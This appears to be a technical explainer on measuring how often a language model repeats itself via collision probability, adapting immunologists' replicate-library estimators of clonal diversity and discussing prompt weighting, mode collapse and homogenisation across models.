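# Estimating how often a language model repeats itself: collision probability from replicate samples

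## What collision probability measures

The collision probability of a language model is the chance that two independent outputs, generated under the same conditions, match. For example, it measures how often two people who send a model the same request get the same answer. Ecologists and immunologists use the same quantity to describe how a population divides into species or cell types. Language model researchers started using it more recently, mostly because they worry that models' answers are too similar.

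For short answers the concern has some basis. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, with requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each request went to each model eight times, always in a fresh conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 returned about 1.4 different words per category over the eight tries, on average, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol about 1.7, where the lowest possible figure is 1. Models do differ. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2, a later model from the same line, did so in only 7. (One-word answers also make it easy to say what counts as "the same". Longer answers need a matching rule, which decides whether two outputs count as the same.)

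### How a model draws an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a prompt, which is the request plus any instructions around it, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then samples one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. Temperature is a setting that divides the scores before softmax. Values below 1 shift probability towards the highest-scoring tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly.

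The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. So a model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings implicitly defines a probability distribution over every text it could produce. Sending the request again draws another sample from this distribution.

Collision probability has to be measured on a fixed prompt. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines a collision as a match between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model always answers "oak" when asked for a tree and "hammer" when asked for a tool. Two users who give it the same prompt are certain to get the same answer. But if equal numbers of answers to both prompts are pooled, two random draws from the pool match only half the time, which makes a completely repetitive model look fairly varied.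 A collision probability therefore applies to a particular prompt and set of settings, and any single figure for "the model" is an average over a chosen set of prompts.

### The sum of squared probabilities

Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the probabilities of the possible outputs. The first draw lands on output i with probability pᵢ. The second draw is independent of the first, so both land on output i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. Two draws can agree on only one output at a time, which means that these chances simply add up:

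θ = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + … = Σ pᵢ²

If a model has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then θ = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so two users get the same answer 38% of the time.

The collision probability θ is easier to picture as a count. If a model had K equally likely outputs, θ would be K × (1/K)² = 1/K. So 1/θ is the effective number of outputs, meaning the number of equally likely outputs that would give the same collision probability. In the example, θ is 0.38 and the effective number is 1/0.38 = 2.63, which is a bit under three because the three answers are not equally common.

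The ecologist Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that only effective numbers behave as people expect a measure of diversity to. A habitat with sixteen equally common species should count as twice as diverse as one with eight. The effective number doubles, from 8 to 16, but the Shannon entropy (the best-known measure of uncertainty) rises only from 3 to 4 bits.

A distribution with an effective number of 2 can have more than two outputs. Gates (2026), in *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics*, shows that probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 give θ = 0.5, as do probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The second distribution has more outputs, which lowers the sum of squares, but its most likely output has a higher probability, which raises the sum by the same amount.

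Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, proves that for a single token, raising the temperature always lowers the collision probability θ unless all the scores are equal. This happens because a higher temperature shifts probability away from the most probable tokens, which contribute most to the sum of squares.

The proof does not apply to whole answers. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, A leads to a thousand equally likely continuations, and B leads to only one. At temperature 1, θ is 0.9²/1000 + 0.1², or about 0.011. At temperature 2, the first-token probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and θ rises to about 0.063 because more of the answers start with B, and those are all identical. The example is contrived, but it shows that θ needs to be measured again when the temperature changes.

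### Other names for the same number

Most of the confusion about this quantity comes from its names. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, introduced it as a measure of "concentration" in a population divided into groups. He interpreted it as the chance that two individuals picked at random belong to the same group, and noted that it ranges from 1/Z, when all Z groups are equally common, to 1, when everyone is in one group. Ecologists have called it Simpson's index or Simpson concentration ever since. Simpson also compared his measure with a "characteristic" that the statistician Yule had devised to study vocabulary. The two differ only by a scale factor and a small correction for sample size.

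Information theorists call −log₂ θ the collision entropy. It is one of the Rényi entropies, which raise the probabilities to different powers. Its order is 2 because θ is the sum of the squared probabilities, and ecologists call 1/θ the diversity of order 2 for the same reason.

The "Gini-Simpson index" usually means 1 − θ, the chance that two draws differ. Jost uses it this way, as do Mora and Walczak in *Quantifying lymphocyte receptor diversity* (2016). But *Estimating Clonality* (Liu, Fire and colleagues, 2014), a paper on how to estimate θ for blood cells, uses the name for θ itself. A reader who confuses the two definitions will mistake a repetitive source for a diverse one.

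The word "clonality" is worse. Liu and colleagues use it for θ. *MPXV H3L elicits broadly directed CD4 T cell responses in mpox patients* instead computes clonality as 1 minus Pielou's evenness, a score that compares the Shannon entropy with the highest value it could take for that number of cell types. And *A phase 1/2 trial of an immune-modulatory vaccine against IDO/PD-L1* reports a "Simpson clonality" that is the square root of θ. All of these are reasonable scores, but they are different numbers, as the three-answer example shows:

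| Name | Formula | Value for 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Value when one output has all the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability, Simpson concentration | θ = Σ pᵢ² | 0.38 | 1 |
| Gini-Simpson index (usual sense) | 1 − θ | 0.62 | 0 |
| Effective number, order-2 diversity | 1/θ | 2.63 | 1 |
| Collision entropy | −log₂ θ | 1.40 bits | 0 bits |
| Simpson clonality | √θ | 0.62 | 1 |
| Clonality from Pielou's evenness | 1 − (Shannon entropy ÷ its maximum) | 0.06 | 1 |

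The Gini-Simpson index and Simpson clonality are almost equal here by coincidence. As outputs become more concentrated, the Gini-Simpson index falls and Simpson clonality rises.

### Why the common outputs decide it

Squaring shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor than large ones. In the example, where θ is 0.38, the most common answer has probability 0.5 and contributes 0.25, about two thirds of θ. The rarest has probability 0.2 and contributes 0.04, about a tenth.

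This leads to simple bounds. Let p_max be the probability of the most common output. Its square is one of the terms in the sum, so θ is at least p_max². And since no pᵢ is larger than p_max, replacing one factor in each square by p_max can only increase the sum, which gives θ ≤ p_max × (p₁ + p₂ + …) = p_max. Therefore

p_max² ≤ θ ≤ p_max

When the most likely output has probability p_max = 0.5, the collision probability θ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. It equals 0.5 when only two outputs occur, each with probability 0.5, and approaches 0.25 when the other half of the probability is spread over a huge number of very rare outputs.

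One of Parikh's requests comes close to that second situation. "Pick a word" drew 816 valid answers from the models, with 122 different words among them, and 372 of the answers were "serendipity". If one treats the shares as probabilities, serendipity alone puts 0.208 into θ. The next four words (apple, ephemeral, hello and lantern) add 0.006 between them. The other 117 words can add at most 0.012, because none of them is more common than lantern. So θ is about 0.22, and the 122 words produce as many matches as four or five equally likely ones would. (This pool mixes all the models, so it describes two answers from the whole field rather than from one model.)

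Common outputs dominate θ, which also makes it measurable. Outputs that each have a probability below one in a thousand can together add at most 0.001 to θ, however many there are. Suppose that one answer has probability 0.3 and a million others share the remaining 0.7 equally. The million contribute about 0.0000005, so θ is almost exactly 0.09. A typical sample of 100 answers would contain 30 copies of the common answer and 70 answers that each appear once. The 30 copies form 435 matching pairs out of 4,950 possible pairs, a share of 0.088. This is close to the true value of 0.09, even though the sample missed more than 99.99% of the possible answers.

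Immunologists rely on this heavily. The human body has roughly 300 billion T cells, according to Mora and Walczak, and counting their distinct receptors would require a guess about those that no blood sample contains. Mora and Walczak expect higher-order diversity measures to be more reliable because these depend mostly on the common types. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that θ can be known well even when the individual frequencies are known poorly. But θ carries very little information about rare outputs. The argument is also weaker when no output is common, because θ is then tiny and a modest sample may contain no matches.

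### Mode collapse and homogenisation

Researchers concerned about sameness in language models often use "homogenisation" and "mode collapse" interchangeably. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes homogenisation as a loss of diversity in a model's output distribution and treats mode collapse as another name for it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models, but call both mode collapse. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, finds the field's vocabulary fragmented and attributes this to authors rarely stating what a task is for.

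Mode collapse and homogenisation are best kept as separate terms. Mode collapse is when one model concentrates its outputs on fewer possibilities than a stated reference distribution, such as human answers to the same question. Homogenisation is when outputs become more alike across users, prompts or models.

The reference matters because a high θ is sometimes correct, as when everyone who asks for the capital of France gets the same answer. Even for open questions, intuition is a poor guide to how varied the answers should be. Parikh compared the pooled model answers with older data from US undergraduates, who had listed as many members of each category as they could. For a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of the undergraduates listed it first. For a country, the undergraduates' answers were more concentrated than the models'. The United States was named by 66%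 of the undergraduates, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to the work of Jiang and colleagues, who had counted responses as convergent above a similarity score of 0.8. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. There was still more convergence than the threshold would predict, but without human answers to the same prompts it is hard to say how much of the similarity is a fault in the models.

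A model can also repeat itself often without giving the same answers as other models. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, but the usual answer across models was a different cheese. Conversely, the open model WizardLM-2 gave about four different words in eight tries at temperature 1, but at temperature 0, where sampling adds almost no variety, its answers were the most conventional of all 105 models.

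If two models give output i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the chance that their answers match is Σ pᵢqᵢ, which is at most the square root of the product of their collision probabilities. Two models with varied outputs therefore rarely match each other. Two repetitive models may match often or never, depending on whether they repeat the same outputs.

A model's outputs can be alike even when no two match exactly. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) covers about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The poems look original to a user who reads only a few, because the heavy reuse of stock words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs is visible only across many poems.

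θ for one model on one prompt is a starting point for assessing both mode collapse and homogenisation. Diagnosing mode collapse also requires the θ of a reference, and diagnosing homogenisation requires comparisons across users, prompts or models, usually over time. Even θ for one model on one prompt is difficult to estimate, because most users of a deployed model see its answers but not the probabilities behind them. Immunologists have the same problem with blood cells, and they estimate θ by comparing replicate sequencing libraries, which are batches prepared separately from one blood sample. Can their estimator give a trustworthy θ for a deployed language model, and how much could we conclude from it about mode collapse and homogenisation?

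## How immunologists estimate it from replicate libraries

Immunologists developed the estimator for B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. A developing B cell assembles its antibody gene from interchangeable pieces of DNA, and the joins between the pieces gain and lose bases at random. Two B cells with the same assembled gene therefore almost always descend from the same ancestor, and all the descendants of one ancestor form a clone. θ is the chance that two randomly chosen B cells belong to the same clone. An infection should raise θ, because B cells whose antibodies bind the virus or bacterium multiply and their clones grow.

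Any blood sample misses nearly all of a person's clones. Liu (2014) suggests that a person realistically has about 20 million B-cell clones. For T cells, *Immune fingerprinting through repertoire similarity* (Dupic, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 100 million to 10 billion. Liu and Olshen, in *lymphclon*, a software package for estimating θ, say that an experiment typically covers well below 0.1% of the clones.

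### Copies that look like clones

A small sample is harder to work with because each cell can produce many sequences. Sequencing machines need far more DNA than a few thousand cells contain, so laboratories first copy it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which roughly doubles the number of molecules in every round. The machine then sequences some of the copies, and each result is called a read. Chance in the early rounds determines which molecules end up with the most copies, so 50 reads of a gene could come from 50 cells of one large clone or from a single cell.

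Immunologists solve this by splitting the DNA into separate portions before running PCR on each, so all copies of one molecule stay in one library. A sequence that appears in two libraries must then come from at least two cells.

*Measurement and Monitoring of Cell Clonality*, a patent application on Justia, applies this rule strictly and draws no conclusion from repeats within a library. It describes six libraries from one healthy person, which together contained 10,921 distinct sequences. Nineteen sequences appeared in two libraries, and none appeared in three or more. Comparing the libraries showed that most sequences with several reads in a single library were PCR copies rather than real clones.

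To compare samples of different sizes, the Justia application divides the number of shared sequences by the number of possible pairs with one sequence from each of two libraries. If the six libraries were about equally large, there were about 50 million such pairs, so 19 matches give a θ of about 0.0000004, or an effective number of about 2.6 million clones. (This is only approximately θ, because a clone with several cells in one library counts once there.)

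### The dengue study

*Convergent antibody signatures in human dengue* (Parameswaran, Liu and colleagues, 2013) used the method to follow an immune response. The study included 44 dengue patients in Nicaragua, 8 patients with other fevers and 8 healthy people. Most of the dengue patients gave blood three times: 2 to 5 days after their symptoms started, a few weeks later, and after about six months. The DNA from each sample went into six independent PCRs.

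Parameswaran and colleagues call their score P(collision). Their text and methods define it as the probability that two arbitrary sequences from different portions of one sample are clonally related. One figure caption describes it differently, as the chance of seeing identical sequences in two or more replicates, which would rise with the number of reads. The idea is older than sequencing. Parameswaran and colleagues cite a 1938 method for estimating the number of fish in a lake, while Galson, Trück and colleagues (2015), in *In-Depth Assessment of Within-Individual and Inter-Individual Variation*, trace the same index to codebreaking.

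The scores were higher during the illness than afterwards:

| Comparison of P(collision) | p-value |
|---|---|
| Dengue patients, during illness vs a few weeks later | 0.0004 |
| Dengue patients, during illness vs about six months later | < 0.0001 |
| Second infections only, during illness vs a few weeks later | 0.0046 |
| Second infections only, during illness vs about six months later | < 0.0001 |
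| During illness, second infections vs first infections | 0.0409 |
| Other fevers vs healthy people | 0.0486 |

Four more comparisons showed no significant difference. Two compared θ in first infections during the illness with θ at each later date, and two compared first with second infections at each later date. With ten comparisons, a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. A strict correction would require p-values below 0.005, which the top four rows meet and the bottom two do not. So the study gives good evidence that θ rises during dengue, at least in second infections, but only weak evidence that it rises more in second infections than in first ones.

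According to Parameswaran and colleagues, the mean of P(collision) does not depend on sequencing depth (the number of reads). However, estimates from fewer reads vary more. Their samples had between 450 and 9,000 reads each, with a median of 2,000. If 2,000 reads are spread evenly over six libraries, they form about 1.7 million pairs. For someone like the healthy person above, with about one match per 2.6 million pairs, a sample of that size would contain no matches about half the time.

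### Comparing two libraries

Liu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the dengue study, wrote out the formula and a model to justify it. Let p be the list of true clone frequencies p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and let f₁ be the list of frequencies observed in replicate 1. Their model is

f₁ = p + ε₁

where ε₁ is the list of errors in replicate 1, one for each clone. It covers both the luck of which cells ended up in the replicate and the noise from copying. Replicate 2 has its own errors, so f₂ = p + ε₂.

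To compare the two replicates, multiply each clone's frequency in one by its frequency in the other, and add up the products. This sum is the inner product of the two lists, written f₁·f₂. Substituting the model gives

f₁·f₂ = (p + ε₁)·(p + ε₂) = p·p + p·ε₂ + ε₁·p + ε₁·ε₂

The first term, p·p, is the sum of the squared true frequencies, which is θ. The next two terms average zero over many repetitions of the experiment, provided that the errors themselves average zero. The last term also averages zero if the errors in the two replicates are independent, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Therefore

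E[f₁·f₂] = θ

where E means the expected value, or long-run average. Nothing in the derivation requires the errors to be small.

The inner product is also the share of read pairs, with one read from each replicate, that belong to the same clone. Suppose that two replicates have ten reads each, and that three clones have 6, 3 and 1 reads in the first and 4, 3 and 3 in the second. The inner product is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.36. Of the 100 possible pairs, 6 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 36 match.

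With more than two replicates, Liu and colleagues average over all pairs of replicates and give more weight to deeper ones. If N_k is the number of reads in replicate k, the formula is

θ̂ = Σ N_k N_l (f_k·f_l) ÷ Σ N_k N_l

where both sums run over all pairs of different replicates k and l. They credit this formula to the dengue study. Since N_k N_l (f_k·f_l) is the number of matching pairs between the two replicates, θ̂ is the total number of matches between replicates divided by the total number of possible ones. This is the between-replicate estimator. *infer.clonality*, the manual page for the main function in lymphclon, describes it as treating every pair of reads from different replicates as a yes-or-no trial that succeeds with probability θ. The trials overlap, because each read belongs to many pairs, but this affects only the scatter of the estimate and not its average.

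The mean also does not depend on depth, because each f_k·f_l has expected value θ whatever the replicate sizes. The same is true of any weighted average of these products whose weights depend only on those sizes.

### Why a single library gives too high a number

A simpler approach, the plug-in estimate, is to square the observed frequencies in one library and add them up. The result is too high even without PCR.

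Suppose the library contains N independent draws. Summing the squared frequencies amounts to picking a draw at random, putting it back, picking again, and asking how often the two picks match. There are N² ordered ways to pick. In N of them the same draw comes up twice, which always counts as a match. The other N(N − 1) involve two different draws and match with probability θ. The expected value is therefore

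[N + N(N − 1)θ] ÷ N² = θ + (1 − θ)/N

so the bias is (1 − θ)/N. If θ = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, the bias is about 0.001 and the plug-in estimate averages about 0.0011, which is eleven times too high. The effective number of clones appears to be about 900 when it is really 10,000. Getting the bias down to a tenth of θ would take about 100,000 draws.

Liu and colleagues are not quite consistent about this bias. They describe the average of the plug-in estimates as "typically extremely biased", but a page later they treat the bias from including within-replicate comparisons as small. Either description can be right, depending on how 1/N compares with θ. If one clone makes up half of a leukaemia patient's B cells, θ is at least 0.25 and a bias of 0.001 hardly matters. For a healthy person, the bias can be thousands of times larger than θ.

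*Immune Fingerprinting through Repertoire Similarity* (2020), the preprint of the paper by Dupic and colleagues, describes the same problem when researchers simulate replicates by repeatedly subsampling one dataset. A sequence with a single read gets an estimated frequency of 1/N, although its true frequency may be far lower, so the simulated replicates share too many sequences.

Leaving out the comparisons of each draw with itself would be enough if PCR didn't make copies. Suppose a library has 10,000 reads from 1,000 cells, exactly ten per cell, and θ is again 0.0001. Without the self-comparisons, each read still matches the nine other copies from its own cell. These matches add about 0.0009, so the estimate averages about 0.001, still ten times too high. Real PCR makes unequal numbers of copies, which increases the error. If one cell's copies made up a tenth of the reads, they would add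 about 0.01. But in a comparison with a second library made from different cells, those copies would match nothing unless that library also contained another member of the clone.

Researchers can also correct for PCR copying directly. In *Immune Repertoire Sequencing Using Molecular Identifiers Enables Accurate Clonality Discovery*, Ma, He and colleagues (2018) label each molecule with a tag, called a molecular identifier, before PCR so that reads with the same tag count only once. But their samples were RNA, and a cell makes many RNA molecules from one gene, so even a perfect count of molecules does not give the number of cells unless one knows how many molecules each cell contributes.

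### What the estimator assumes

Liu and colleagues assume that each replicate is unbiased, so that every clone's observed frequency equals its true frequency on average. This assumption allows for random PCR noise but not for a consistent bias toward certain sequences. Suppose two clones are equally common, so that θ is 0.5, but PCR copies one of them twice as well in every replicate. The observed frequencies then centre on 2/3 and 1/3, and the estimate of θ centres on 5/9, or about 0.56. Adding replicates would not help, since they all have the same distortion.

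They also assume that there are no false clones, so a gene that is absent from the blood never appears in the data. This follows from unbiasedness, because measured frequencies cannot be negative and so can average zero only if they are always zero. Reading errors violate this assumption. A random error gives a read a unique sequence, which removes a real match and lowers the estimate. An artefact that recurs in several replicates creates false matches and raises it. Parameswaran and colleagues trained a classifier to remove recurring artefacts and also filtered out common reading errors. Galson and colleagues instead grouped nearly identical sequences, allowing one difference for every 12 amino acids in the most variable part of the antibody. Stricter limits separated some sequences that probably belonged together, and much looser ones started to merge sequences from unrelated cells.

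Two cells can also produce the same gene independently. Dupic and colleagues count such cells as one clone because their data cannot distinguish this from shared descent. Qi, Liu and colleagues checked how much this mattered in *Diversity and clonal selection in the human T-cell repertoire* (2014). They used lymphclon on five replicate libraries for each type of T cell, from four adults aged 20 to 35 and five aged 70 to 85. For naive T cells, which have not yet responded to an infection, θ was more than 100 times higher in the older group for CD8 cells and more than 10 times higher for CD4 cells, the two major types.

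If these matches had come from genes that many people produce independently, the same sequences should have turned up in different people. In the older adults, 4.8% of the frequent CD4 sequences and 9.2% of the frequent CD8 sequences did, compared with 19% and 14.7% in the young adults. False matches therefore probably inflated the young adults' scores more, so they cannot explain why the older adults' scores were higher.

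The remaining assumption is that errors are independent between replicates, which depends largely on the laboratory design. Parameswaran and colleagues used the cells' own DNA. Each B cell has a single copy of its assembled antibody gene, so the gene from one cell could enter only one of the six reactions. RNA is riskier, because one cell's many RNA molecules can end up in several reactions, where the cell would match itself. Qi and colleagues started from RNA but avoided this problem by making each library from a separate batch of cells. Galson and colleagues computed their index from repeated PCRs on RNA-derived material from the same batch of cells, so some of their matches may come from single cells. According to the *infer.clonality* manual page, users should merge replicates that share the same starting molecules, so that the software never compares them with each other.

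### Weighting replicates by their noise

Eight replicates form 28 pairs, and each pair gives an unbiased estimate of θ. The between-replicate estimator weights these estimates by depth. This is not ideal when copying is erratic, because a deep replicate can still be noisy if a few molecules supply most of its reads. Liu and colleagues try to estimate each replicate's noise and give the noisier ones less weight.

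The error in one pair's estimate is

f_k·f_l − θ = p·ε_k + p·ε_l + ε_k·ε_l

Estimates with no replicate in common have unrelated errors, but two that share replicate k both contain the term p·ε_k, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Their covariance depends on the noise in replicate k. Liu and colleagues treat the relevant noise as a fixed fraction of a replicate's total noise, so they only need to estimate the total for each replicate.

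Immunologists estimate each replicate's noise from its plug-in estimate. For replicate k, the plug-in estimate f_k·f_k is on average θ plus the average squared size of the replicate's errors, so the amount by which it exceeds the between-replicate estimate measures the replicate's noise. They use these amounts to build a table of covariances between the 28 estimates, then compute the weights that would give the lowest variance if the table were correct.

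The table is itself an estimate, and inverting it to compute the weights can greatly magnify its errors. Liu and colleagues counter this with shrinkage, which means averaging the table with a simpler, more stable one. They use three simpler tables. The first gives every pair the same variance and sets all covariances to zero. The second keeps each pair's own variance but also sets the covariances to zero. The third keeps each pair's own variance and gives any two pairs that share a replicate the same low covariance.

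This leaves five estimates of θ: the between-replicate estimate, one from the table without shrinkage, and three from the shrunken tables. The software combines them using a jackknife. It leaves out one replicate at a time, recomputes all five estimates, and measures how much each varies and how much they vary together. The final estimate is an average of the five, with weights based on those measurements. According to the *infer.clonality* page, combining the estimates this way requires at least four replicates.

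Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 200,000 clones and eight replicates, six with 1,000 cells each and two with 10,000 each. They report that it can cut the mean squared error by more than 98% compared with the between-replicate estimator, which makes a typical error about one-seventh as large.

There is reason for caution about this number, because the paper reports only one simulation, with more to be reported elsewhere. The simulated population has about a hundred times fewer clones than Liu considers realistic for B cells, and it includes neither reading errors nor systematic PCR bias. It does include very erratic copying, since each replicate gets a random number from a Pareto distribution so heavy-tailed that its mean is infinite. This makes the replicates very unequal in quality, and reweighting should help most in that situation.

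The mathematics also has gaps, and Liu and colleagues say that parts of their argument are heuristic. For example, their variance formula for a single pair omits the contribution of ε_k·ε_l, which is the largest part when two replicates have hardly any matches. The weights could still be useful in practice, since they don't have to be exactly right to be an improvement. But the evidence for the size of the improvement comes from the simulation.

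### Estimating θ without knowing the frequencies

When a few clones are common, they account for most of θ, and even a small sample includes them. But researchers can also estimate θ well when every clone is rare and their estimates of the individual frequencies are very inaccurate. For example, if there are a million equally common clones, θ is one in a million. Two replicates of 10,000 cells each, with no copying noise, together contain at most 20,000 of the clones, or 2%. A clone with one cell in a replicate gets an estimated frequency a hundred times too high, and nearly all the others get zero, so these estimates are useless as a description of the population.

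But the two replicates form 100 million pairs, about 100 of which should match. The number of matches typically varies by about 10, so the estimate of θ is usually within about 10% of the truth. The error for each clone is large, but on average the errors raise the sum as much as they lower it, so they mostly cancel when the products are added over all the clones.

Doubling the number of cells in both replicates quadruples the number of pairs. This rapid growth in pairs explains the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance of a shared birthday. For K equally likely outcomes, matches start to appear once the sample size reaches roughly the square root of K. *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index* (2023) connects the paradox with what physicists call Ma's square-root regime, in which one can estimate entropy long before the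 sample covers the distribution.

Qi and colleagues could give only a lower bound, however, on the total number of clones. That bound was two to five times lower in the older adults, a modest change compared with the more than 100-fold rise in θ for one type of T cell, because a few clones had grown very large while most of the variety remained.

### Why independent model samples need less machinery

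Independent outputs from a language model have no equivalent of PCR copies. If someone sends a prompt 800 times and receives 800 independent answers, every match between two of them is a real collision. Matches within a batch therefore need not be ignored, and the natural choice is the pair-count estimator, the share of all distinct pairs that match.

This estimator is unbiased because every pair matches with probability θ. It also has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator, whatever the model's distribution. If another unbiased estimator depends on the order of the answers or on how they fall into batches, we can recompute it for every possible shuffle of the answers and average the results. Because the answers are independent draws from one distribution, shuffling does not change the expected value, and averaging cannot increase the variance. Averaging the between-replicate estimator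 this way gives the pair count, because every pair of answers ends up in different batches equally often.

The averaged estimator depends only on how many times each answer occurred. Could two different estimators of this kind both be unbiased? Their difference would have an expected value of zero for every possible distribution. That expected value is a polynomial in the probabilities, with one term for each possible set of counts, and all its terms have the same degree. Such a polynomial is zero for every distribution only if all its coefficients are zero, so the two estimators must be identical. The pair count is therefore the only candidate. (Statisticians know this argument as the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem.)

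The between-replicate estimator is only slightly less precise than one that uses every pair. Eight replicates of 100 answers contain 319,600 distinct pairs, of which 280,000 are between replicates. Leaving out the within-replicate pairs raises the variance by about 14% when matches are rare.

The reweighting of Liu and colleagues should help much less here, because it helps when some replicates are far noisier than their size suggests. With independent draws, the average squared error in a batch of N answers is (1 − θ)/N, so batches of equal size are equally noisy. Similarly, the *infer.clonality* page warns against one very strong form of shrinkage because it removes the useful signal and performance drops to that of the simple estimate. A slightly biased estimator can sometimes have a lower mean squared error than the best unbiased one, so some gain is still possible, but a gain close to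 98% is unlikely.

All of this depends on the answers being independent. If a service stores an answer and sends it again, the repeats are much like PCR copies, and comparing separately collected batches becomes useful again.

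## Choosing the prompts, settings and models to measure

A language model has a separate collision probability for each combination of prompt, system prompt (the instructions a provider or developer puts before the user's request), temperature, output format, tools and model version, because changing any of these can change the probabilities of the answers. Researchers therefore have to hold all of them fixed while collecting samples, and report them along with θ.

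### One prompt or many

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y. The collision probability for that prompt is

θ(x) = Σ_y p(y|x)²

Most studies use many prompts. If v(x) is the weight of prompt x, and the weights add up to 1, the average collision probability is

θ_avg = Σ_x v(x) θ(x)

This is the chance of a match when someone picks one prompt at random and sends it twice. If they instead pick two prompts independently and send each once, the chance of a match is

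θ_cross = Σ_x Σ_x′ v(x) v(x′) Σ_y p(y|x) p(y|x′)

If a model always answers "oak" to one prompt and "hammer" to another, and both prompts are equally common, θ_avg is 1 and θ_cross is 0.5. With 31 equally common prompts, each with a different fixed answer, θ_avg would still be 1 but θ_cross would be 1/31, or about 0.03, even though the model is just as repetitive on each prompt.

Pooling the outputs from all the prompts and computing θ for the pool gives θ_cross. This is never larger than θ_avg, because θ_avg minus θ_cross equals the variance of p(y|x) across prompts, summed over all outputs, and variances cannot be negative. The two are equal only if every prompt gives the same distribution of outputs.

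θ_avg is not the collision probability of the pool, although both describe two draws from the same model. Skobelev and colleagues point out that two outputs are independent once the prompt is fixed, but need not be when they share a randomly chosen prompt. In the example, anyone who sees "oak" knows that the other answer to the same prompt is also "oak".

Diversity scores that ignore the prompts can rate a model's outputs as diverse just because the prompts differ. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird from the image generator DALL·E 3. The first set had many breeds, although the prompts were similar. The second had the same dog and bird in different scenes, because the prompts described different scenes. Scores that ignore the prompts rated the second set as more diverse, while the paper's proposed scores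 favored the first.

The reciprocal of one of their scores, Conditional-RKE, is the plug-in estimate of θ_avg when prompts and outputs count as similar only if they are identical and every prompt has the same number of samples. It therefore has that estimate's upward bias.

θ_cross is still useful for checking whether a model gives similar outputs to different requests. For that purpose it is better to leave out pairs that share a prompt, which in the oak and hammer example leaves a collision probability of zero.

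### Which prompts to include

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of model. In the One-Word Census, Parikh found that "Sahara" made up 99% of all the models' answers for a desert, while "honesty", the most common answer for a virtue, made up only 23%. By the bounds on θ, the pooled collision probability is at least 0.98 for deserts and at most 0.23 for virtues. A test with many prompts like the desert one will make any model look repetitive, so averages from different sets of prompts are not comparable.

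An average θ can also be far from the θ of any individual prompt. If one prompt has θ = 1 (one effective output) and another has θ = 0.01 (a hundred effective outputs), the average is 0.505, which corresponds to about two effective outputs. It is safer to publish θ for each prompt as well as the average.

For a deployed product, the natural weight for each prompt x is its share of real traffic, v(x). Estimating the chance that two users who sent the same prompt got the same answer instead requires weights proportional to v(x)², because two random users both send x with probability v(x)². If two prompts have 90% and 10% of the traffic, squaring gives the first about 99% of the weight.

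Small changes in wording can matter too. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, the answers were split between diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%), which gives a pooled θ of about 0.23. For "a precious stone", 88% of answers were diamond, so θ is at least 0.77. The 88% figure comes from an earlier panel of 44 models. When Parikh retested 41 of them on the "gemstone" wording, their most common answer had changed from sapphire in July 2026 to diamond in September and October. This case may be unusual, since in *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of output diversity, sending a different paraphrase each time made the answers only marginally more varied.

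The order of options in a prompt can also affect the model's answer, so each order should count as a separate prompt. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o-mini often chose the first of two options whatever their stated odds, while Llama-3.1-8B often chose the second. If a researcher shuffles two options and the model always chooses the first, θ is 1 for each order but 0.5 for the pooled answers.

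### Matches between models and across users

People who use different models can also get the same answer. The chance of this is the collision probability between the two models,

θ_pq = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Now suppose that many users send the same prompt, and that a share w_a of them use model a. Two random users are on models a and b with probability w_a w_b, so the chance that they get the same answer is

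θ_users = Σ_a Σ_b w_a w_b θ_ab

where θ_aa is model a's own collision probability. Population geneticists use the same kind of sum. In *Assessment of the Global Variance Effective Size of Subdivided Populations*, the chance that two gene copies differ is a weighted sum over pairs of subpopulations.

For example, suppose that 60% of users have a model that answers "oak" with probability 0.9 and "maple" with probability 0.1, and the rest have a model that answers "oak" with probability 0.2 and "maple" with probability 0.8. The models' own collision probabilities are 0.82 and 0.68, and the one between them is 0.26. So

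θ_users = 0.36 × 0.82 + 0.16 × 0.68 + 2 × 0.24 × 0.26 = 0.53

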